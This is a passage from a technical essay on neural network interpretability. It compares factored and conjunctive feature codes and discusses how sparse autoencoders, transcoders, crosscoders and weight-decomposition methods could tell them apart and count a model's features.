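The effects of the combination latents contain the missing information, but only because they are measurements of the later layer, and the original argument was that such measurements are needed. One could use these effects as a test by checking, for each of many later neurons, whether all the red latents affect it in the same way (own suggestion). The critic's method also needs a latent for every kind of red object. If the SAE's training data contained no red triangles, its dictionary gives no basis for predicting how a red triangle would affect the later layer.

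### Animals and their attributes

A later thought experiment from one of the researchers describes a language model that reads the same activations in two ways at once. The model represents a thousand animals in a 50-dimensional space. The space has 50 directions for attributes, such as furriness, size and tail length, and each animal's vector is a particular mixture of them. In 50 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14, so the model can also pick out one animal quite well with an inner product.

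Some circuits, meaning small parts of the network's computation, use representations of particular animals. For example, one might retrieve facts about elephants. Others use attributes, such as a circuit that links furry animals to allergies. The size attribute might also apply to houses and economies.

No single list of directions makes all these circuits simple to describe. If the list contains animals, the elephant circuit has one connection, but a circuit that reads size has a thousand small ones. If it contains attributes, the size circuit is simple, but the elephant circuit has 50 connections. Listing all 1,050 directions doesn't help. The animal directions alone add up to the full activation, and so do the attribute directions, so using both at full strength would count the activation twice. Halving the strengths fixes the total, but then the elephant circuit gets half its input from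 the elephant latent and half from the 50 attributes, and every other circuit has the same problem.

In this example, the interaction terms could be zero because each animal is represented as a sum of attributes, but some circuits treat an animal as a unit. A geometric test would then find a purely factored code and miss this use of the representation (own inference).

Several readers objected that such a model has no real concept of an elephant, because it couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with identical attributes. They would want a dictionary to list only the attributes, which can vary freely. One reply was that the attributes, like individual neurons, would be a poor guide to circuits that look up particular animals. Another was that the example would still work if the model could tell such animals apart. The space could have 100 dimensions, with 50 for attributes and 50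 in which each animal has its own random vector, and the circuits would still depend on different directions.

The researcher guessed that cases like this are common in language models but offered no measurements. Chanin and colleagues' latent for the word "short" is at least a partial example. The model's spelling depended on a direction that "short" shares with other words beginning with S, while other parts of the model presumably need information about which word it is.

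### Swapping one factor

A more direct test of the coloured shapes is to swap only the colour. Researchers take the activation for a red circle, subtract the red part, add the blue part, and run the later layers on the result. The output should then match the output for a blue circle. Ehrlich and colleagues made swaps of this kind with the beliefs in their small transformers, and Makelov and colleagues swapped one animal for another in a story with little effect on the model's prediction about the sport.

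A successful swap shows that the layer's code is additive, but not that later layers read colour separately from shape (own derivation). In an additive code, the edited activation is exactly the activation for a real blue circle. The network with one neuron per combination would therefore also pass the test, because its blue-circle neuron would fire as usual.

The two networks behave differently on a combination that was absent from training. Suppose training included every object except blue circles. A neuron that responds to blue will respond to the edited activation as it does to any other blue object. A network that learned a detector for each combination in its training data has none for blue circles, and its three detectors stay at zero. The swap is a more precise test than showing the network a picture of a blue circle, because it bypasses earlier layers, which might fail on the unfamiliar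 object. For a language model trained on a large part of the internet, it is hard to find a combination that was absent from training.

### Directions in the next layer's weights

The weights of the next layer also provide evidence. The weights into a neuron form a direction, and a neuron that responds only to colour has weights along the colour vectors. But the direction alone does not always show what a neuron detects, because a neuron with equal weights on red and square may respond only when both are present or when either is, depending on its threshold.

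The next layer's weights can reveal directions that can't be identified from activations alone. Suppose a layer of ten neurons receives a number and helps compute its square. Each neuron contributes one piece of the approximation, and the next layer takes a weighted sum of the pieces. Only the direction given by those weights matters, and nothing in the activations distinguishes it from the other directions in the ten-dimensional space. It is easy to find here because the layer computes only one function. If 40,000 neurons computed 80,000 such functions at once, with ten neurons for each, the directions would overlap and we couldn't simply read them from the weights.

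Attention heads are convenient to study in a real model because the product of two of a head's weight matrices determines what it copies between tokens. In Llama-2-7b, a language model from Meta, some heads copy the meaning of a word and others copy the exact token. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) added up these products for 80 of the heads that copy meaning, applied the total to the model's activations for single words, and used the results for arithmetic such as Athens − Greece + China, where the right answer is Beijing. The nearest word vector was the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the original activations. The heads that copy tokens gave better results for changes in a word's form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

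The 256 strongest of the 4,096 directions in each transformation were enough to produce these results. The relation between a capital and its country is therefore closer to additive in the part of the activation that certain heads read than in the whole activation, and a geometric test on the whole activation would have underestimated how additive the relation is. The two kinds of head also read different aspects of the same word, which is the same kind of disagreement as in the animals example.

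Feucht and colleagues compared vectors but did not put the computed vector for Beijing back into the model to see what it would write, so this isn't a swap test. The nearest word can also be the correct one even if the code isn't purely additive. For some grammatical changes, the nearest vector often belonged to one of the words in the sum, such as "dance" instead of "dancing". As in the held-out test, such errors are a sign of large interaction terms.

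### Dictionaries that use several layers

Two methods related to the SAE use more than one layer's activations. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, using a wide set of sparse latents. A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of several layers from one set of latents. Both might therefore find the factors that later layers use.

However, the preference for combinations carries over to both transcoders and crosscoders (own derivation). If a layer reads colour and shape separately and adds the results, its output for a red square is the output for red plus the output for square. A transcoder can produce this sum with one latent that detects red squares, instead of two. For a crosscoder, one can join the activations of several layers end to end into one longer vector. If the red square is a sum of two parts in each layer, it is also a sum of two parts in the longer vector,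 so the single-layer calculation applies unchanged. In the original argument, transcoders and crosscoders were considered a step in the right direction, but the standard versions were acknowledged to have this weakness.

They also mentioned training dictionaries for several layers together and penalising the connections between latents. With coloured shapes, this penalty would favour separate latents for colour and shape. A later latent for "red" needs one connection if the earlier layer has a red latent, but two if it has separate latents for red squares and red circles. Whether the dictionaries would then learn the factored code depends on how the penalty on connections compares with the ordinary sparsity penalty (own inference).

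### Decomposing the weights

The remaining approach is to take the weights apart. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and looks for components that add up to it. The network should need as few components as possible for any given input, and each component should be as simple as possible. For example, if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, one component should hold that fact even if it is spread over several layers, and removing that component should not change the network's output on inputs that don't involve the sky. In three toy models whose mechanisms were known, the method recovered them with small errors. But it required a lot of compute, and the number of active components had to be chosen in advance.

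Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the large components with simpler ones that each read one direction and write one direction. A second network, trained alongside them, estimates which components matter for the current input. Training then turns down all the others by random amounts, and the output should stay the same.

This requirement should distinguish the two networks with identical activations (own derivation). Suppose one tried to give the first network, whose neurons take plain inner products, a component that matters only for red squares. Removing it must have no effect on the other three objects, so it must contribute nothing to them. But in an additive code,

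x(red square) = x(red circle) + x(blue square) − x(blue circle)

and weights act linearly, so a component that contributes nothing to the objects on the right contributes nothing to red squares either. No such component can exist. In the second network it can, because the ReLU hides its contribution to the other objects. For a red circle, the input to the red-square neuron is −1 with the component and −3 without it, and the output is 0 both times.

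One of the toy experiments shows the same principle. Bushnaq and colleagues took Elhage and colleagues' small network, with five features in two dimensions, and inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged. A transcoder could describe this step with ever more latents, each for a narrower set of inputs. Weight decomposition found two components, the fewest that can make up a two-dimensional identity matrix. It didn't find five because the matrix doesn't treat the layer's five features separately.

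The new method also corrected an earlier result. In a toy model that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, the original method had split the output weights into 100 components, roughly one for each input feature. The new method found a single block that the network uses as a whole. The error probably came from a poor choice for the number of active components, so methods that work on weights can also impose structure that the network doesn't have.

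### Weight decomposition in language models

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their training procedure makes random changes and also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. On average, the model needed 205 of about 10,000 active components for each token.

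To look for feature splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available components from half to four times the number in their main experiment. The decomposition used between 6,500 and 7,000 components each time, whereas transcoders for the same model used nearly all their latents, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. They attribute the difference to the removal test. If the method replaced one broad component with many narrow ones, some of the idle ones would stay partly on during the test and make the output too large.

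A stable number of components doesn't show whether they correspond to factors or combinations, but in one example a model detects a combination using reusable parts. One component in an attention layer responds to the word "it" and another to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. Attention multiplies the signals from two tokens, so together the two components detect phrases such as "it is" without a separate component for the phrase. However, this example combines words at two positions rather than two properties of one object.

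The decomposition is far from exact. At best, the model using only the components marked as important predicted text about as well as the original had after roughly 12% of its training. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging removals of components marked as unimportant, the KL divergence from the original's predictions was 0.83 (zero means identical predictions). After 320 steps, it was 40. Some components marked as unimportant must therefore matter in certain combinations.

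It is also unclear whether the method works on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared it with their own method, which ties each weight component to a feature in the activations. They decomposed one matrix in each of three models, then showed a language model five text examples and asked it to pick the one that did not activate the same component as the other four. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

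| Model | Components tied to activation features | Method of Bushnaq and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57% | 22% |

The developers made this comparison themselves, and Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed a whole model at once instead of a single matrix. Still, the low scores for the two larger models give reason to doubt that the method transfers to them without changes.

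The alternative may bring back the original problem, though (own inference). Cao and colleagues use a sparse encoder to select the active components, and they limit the average number active at once. They left out the removal test because it gave mixed or worse results. Without that test, a component could switch on only for red squares and reproduce the layer's whole output for them. The limit favours this solution because it uses one component, whereas handling colour and shape separately would use two. Cao and colleagues point out that a transcoder is a special case of their method, and transcoder training also favours using fewer active components.

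## How the choice of code changes the number of features

The number of features in a network depends on which code it uses and on what counts as a feature. For five colours and three shapes, a conjunctive code has fifteen features and a factored code has eight. Colour and shape could also be counted as just two features if a single feature can have several dimensions, as Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) allow in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*.

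Counting dimensions avoids the argument over what "feature" means, but the result still depends on the code. After the mean is subtracted, a factored code for the 15 objects varies in six dimensions, four for colour and two for shape, while a conjunctive code varies in 14. The eight extra dimensions can hold interaction terms, though a network may use only some of them. A network with a factored code plus one extra vector for red squares has nine features in seven dimensions (own arithmetic).

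With more factors, the counts move much further apart.

| | 5 colours, 3 shapes | 6 factors with 10 values each |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | 2 | 6 |
| Factor values | 8 | 60 |
| Combinations | 15 | 1,000,000 |
| Dimensions, factored code | 6 | 54 |
| Dimensions, conjunctive code | 14 | 999,999 |

Codes between the fully factored and the fully conjunctive have an intermediate number of features. For example, a network with a direction for each of the 60 values and another for every pair of values from different factors would have 1,560 features in 1,269 dimensions (own arithmetic).

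Shai and colleagues could distinguish 10 dimensions from 242 because they had built the data and knew its factors. Nobody has a list of the factors for a language model, so researchers have estimated the number of features from the size of dictionaries, how often concepts appear in text, and the size of the model.

### Counting latents

In 2022, researchers made an early attempt to count features by varying the width of a dictionary. They first planted 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as features recovered the features almost completely. When a dictionary was too wide, some of its latents died, meaning they stopped firing on any input. The researchers hoped to find the number of features in a real model by widening the dictionary until latents began to die.

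They tried this on a language model with 31 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. In most layers, no latents died even in the largest dictionaries, which suggested more than 100,000 features. Their other two methods didn't confirm this. The loss fell sharply at around 1,000 latents and was flat at around 32,000, while dictionaries of different sizes had too little in common to give an estimate. One of the researchers later regretted publishing a number because many people had read too much into it. The same researcher strongly suspected that the dictionaries had not trained for long enough.

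The method would also count combinations. If a network has a factored code for the fifteen coloured shapes, a ninth latent need not die, because it can represent a combination and lower the sparsity penalty. Latents would be superfluous only after the fifteenth (own derivation). The planted features couldn't reveal this problem because they did not come in sets, like colours and shapes, in which exactly one member is always present.

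Bricken and colleagues used the number of live latents, and how often they fired, to judge whether training had gone well, not to count the features in their model. They conjecture that small dictionaries summarise clusters of true features, which would make finding the correct number less important than it might seem. If Till is right that wide dictionaries fill up with combinations, a wider dictionary gives a worse count.

 

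Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three far larger dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The dictionaries had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. About 2%, 35% and 65% of these, respectively, never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token.

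Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents, so these latents did not mean that the model had run out of features. Even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could list them all. They took this as a sign that the model has many more features than they had found. But they also point out that a concept may not need its own latent, since latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A borough without a latent might therefore be a feature that the dictionary missed, or a combination of features that it already has (own inference). The number of live latents can be higher or lower than the number of features, because it includes combinations and leaves out rare features.

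Researchers still often call latents features. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The total reaches millions only when many dictionaries are added together. The smallest model has 28 layers, and three of the larger dictionaries per layer give 5.5 million latents (own arithmetic). A feature that persists across layers would be counted many times in this total. On the outputs of attention layers, the larger dictionaries also preserved the model's predictions less consistently than the smaller ones with the same L0, and He and colleagues suggest that feature splitting and absorption may be the cause. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes the width of the dictionary, which the experimenter chooses, from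 the number of features, which is unknown.

### Extrapolating from text and from model size

Templeton and colleagues also examined which concepts had latents, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. More common concepts were more likely to have a latent. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, it would take about a billion live latents to have an even chance of finding one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

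Using the rule to estimate the number of features requires assuming that each concept the model knows is a feature. The estimate would then include any combination that people have a word for. Combinations without a word would follow much the same rule. Suppose two factors vary independently, and the nth most common value of each has a frequency proportional to 1/n. The frequency of the nth most common pair is then roughly proportional to log(n)/n, which falls almost as fast as 1/n (own derivation). A dictionary built from pairs in order of frequency would therefore be hard to distinguish from one built from single features.

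A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* roughly estimated the number of features in Claude 3 Sonnet from the model's width. Theory and experiments on memorisation suggest that the number of things a model can store grows with the square of its width. Anthropic hasn't published Sonnet's width, but the commenter guessed about 8,200, which gives 67 million features. This is an estimate of capacity and would be the same for either code. A model also stores facts about particular combinations, so the estimate isn't a count of factor values.

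### A growing dictionary on factored data

When the network's code is purely factored, a wider dictionary can lower the sparsity penalty by joining factors, as in the earlier example with four factors. The table gives the same calculation for six factors with ten values each. All the dictionaries in the table reconstruct every input exactly (own arithmetic).

| One latent for each | Latents | L0 | L1 |
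|---|---|---|---|
| Single value | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Pair of values, with the factors in three pairs | 300 | 3 | 4.24 |
| Triple of values, with the factors in two triples | 2,000 | 2 | 3.46 |
| Complete combination | 1,000,000 | 1 | 2.45 |

The sparsity penalty keeps falling as the SAE grows from 60 latents to a million, although the network never has more than 60 vectors. If some values are more common than others, latents for the most common combinations reduce the penalty most, so an SAE that trains well would give its new latents to rarer and rarer combinations as it grows. Most of these latents would count as live under Templeton and colleagues' test. If all the combinations are equally common, each occurs about ten times in 10 million inputs, so almost a million latents would count as live.

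Neither a growing number of latents nor a steadily falling total loss is evidence that the number of features is growing. Real dictionaries do find new features as they grow, as Leask and colleagues showed with their stitching experiments, but the number of latents doesn't show what share of the added latents represent new features.

### Continuous features

A dictionary can also use several latents for a single feature if that feature varies continuously. Michaud and colleagues assume an SAE has a fixed number of latents to divide among features, and ask which division gives the lowest loss. If each feature is either on or off, a second latent for the same feature doesn't lower the loss. An SAE with N latents then finds the N most common features, so the number of latents is a fair count of the features found unless there are more latents than features.

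The result can change if a feature's values lie on a curve or surface, called a feature manifold. In SAEs trained on points from a circle, the loss continued to fall slightly as dozens of latents each covered a shorter arc. An SAE might therefore cover a common manifold with more and more latents instead of finding rarer features.

The number of features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds grows with its number of latents, N, at a rate that depends on two exponents. Suppose the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features (own arithmetic). In one simulation, where the most common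 feature was a manifold with β well below α and all the others were on or off, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this. Hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05, and the higher-dimensional ones could absorb at least 10,000 latents. But when the feature's strength also varied, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. They think this is probably the strongest argument against the problem arising in practice.

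The value of α is even less certain. They estimated it at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents fire in published SAEs for Gemma 2, where frequency was proportional to rank raised to a power between −0.57 and −0.74. With these powers, the formula above gives a negative α, so they appear to have overlooked the 1 in its exponent. They also warn that latents for combinations could distort such an estimate.

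Their model assumes that each latent serves only one feature, so it leaves out combinations, but these could have a similar effect. In the six-factor example, the L1 falls from 6 to 2.45 while the number of latents grows by a factor of about 17,000, which corresponds to an average β of about 0.09 (own arithmetic). The comparison is rough, since the L1 stops falling once every combination has a latent. Still, it suggests that combinations of common values could use up a large share of a dictionary before it represented the rare features, much as in Till's example with three features.

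### When scaling curves could separate the codes

Curves of reconstruction error against width at several fixed values of L0 could separate the two codes (own suggestion), whereas a curve of total loss against width can't. On the factored data above, the error can reach zero with 60 latents if six may be active at once, with 300 if three may be, and only with a million if the limit is one. If the network has a million perpendicular directions, one for each combination, the dictionary needs about a million latents whatever the limit. So the code is probably factored if the error levels off at a much smaller width when L0 is higher.

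A single curve of error against dictionary size could easily mislead. With an L0 of 3, the 60 factor latents can reproduce only half of each vector's squared length. Widening the dictionary to 300 latents removes the error, which looks like the discovery of 240 new features.

The test would be hard to run on ordinary text, because rare features would keep the error falling at every width that researchers could train. Prompts that combine a few known factors would be more practical. Researchers could also check the cosine similarity between latents. When many latents cover one manifold, neighbouring latents have a similarity close to 1. Latents for complete combinations that differ in one of six values have a similarity of 0.83, and latents for pairs that share one value have 0.5 (own arithmetic). Michaud and colleagues found few latents with a very close neighbour in the SAEs for Gemma 2,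 which is evidence against dense coverage of manifolds but not against latents for combinations.

### Latents that persist

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that as a dictionary grows, it recovers more of a fixed set of basic features, which they call atoms. They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day. The word "sidewalktree" would save effort, but describing a tree on its own would take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are better. Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary with a suitable L0 recovers the most common atoms first, even if it is too small to hold them all.

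In this account, feature splitting is temporary and goes away once the SAE has enough latents. An SAE with only one latent to cover pets, dogs and cats learns a general pet direction. With two, it learns one latent for pet plus dog and another for pet plus cat, so no latent fires for all pets. With three, it can represent pet, dog and cat separately, and the general pet latent returns.

They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. A latent for words starting with "a" became less complete at intermediate sizes and recovered at the largest size. The dip disappeared when they gave the smaller dictionaries the same L0 as the largest, so too low an L0 was probably the main cause.

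These results count against the view that wider dictionaries contain only finer and finer combinations. However, two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, so a latent for "red square" could match a latent for "red", with which it has a similarity of 0.71. Matching latents by when they fire is stricter, because the correlation between "red" and "red square" is only about 0.53 when all fifteen objects are equally common (own arithmetic). By that measure, 60% of the latents persisted in one model and 66% in the other.

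The theory also rules out combined features in fewer cases than the sidewalk example suggests (own derivation). Trees can appear without sidewalks, but a colour always appears with a shape, so one latent per coloured shape is enough if the strengths are fixed. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem excludes this case by assuming that every set of atoms up to a certain size can occur together, with varying strengths. Their theorems also exclude dictionaries in which a few directions are linearly dependent, such as those for red, square and red square, but ordinary SAE training allows them. Peng and colleagues treat the total number of atoms as unknown and probably very large, so their theory offers a possible approach to finding the number but doesn't supply it.

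### How crowded the layer has to be

If the network uses a factored code, it may need much less superposition than the size of its dictionaries suggests. A 1,000-dimensional layer has room for the 60 factor vectors at right angles to one another, but not for a million combination vectors.

More features don't always cause more interference. The conjunctive code has only one direction active at a time, while the factored code has six. With a million random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the strongest false signal from one active direction would be only about 17% of that direction's strength (own estimate). By Olah's capacity argument, a layer can store many features if they rarely or never combine, so a conjunctive code could also fit in the layer.

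A factored code does not always avoid superposition either. Three factors with 5,000 values each need 15,000 vectors, which is fifteen times the number of dimensions in this layer. Language models have factors of this size. A 2022 paper that arrived at 100,000 features noted that its model's vocabulary was already of a similar order, and the current token is only one factor.

### Combinations that a model has to store

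Some combinations need their own features regardless of the sparsity penalty. Templeton and colleagues found latents for individual people, including Amelia Earhart, Abraham Lincoln and Rosalind Franklin. Earhart's disappearance in 1937 doesn't follow from her separate properties, just as the danger signalled by a red triangle doesn't follow from its colour and shape. The model therefore needs a direction or a neuron specific to her at some layer.

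A network that stores first names and surnames separately, and adds a feature for each person it knows about, needs more features than a purely factored code but far fewer than a complete conjunctive code. Suppose a model knows 1,000 first names and 10,000 surnames, and facts about 100,000 people with different full names. A purely factored code for the names has 11,000 features, a complete conjunctive code has 10 million, and the mixed code has 111,000. Most features in the mixed code are combinations, and their number depends on how many people the model has learned about, not on how many full names are possible.
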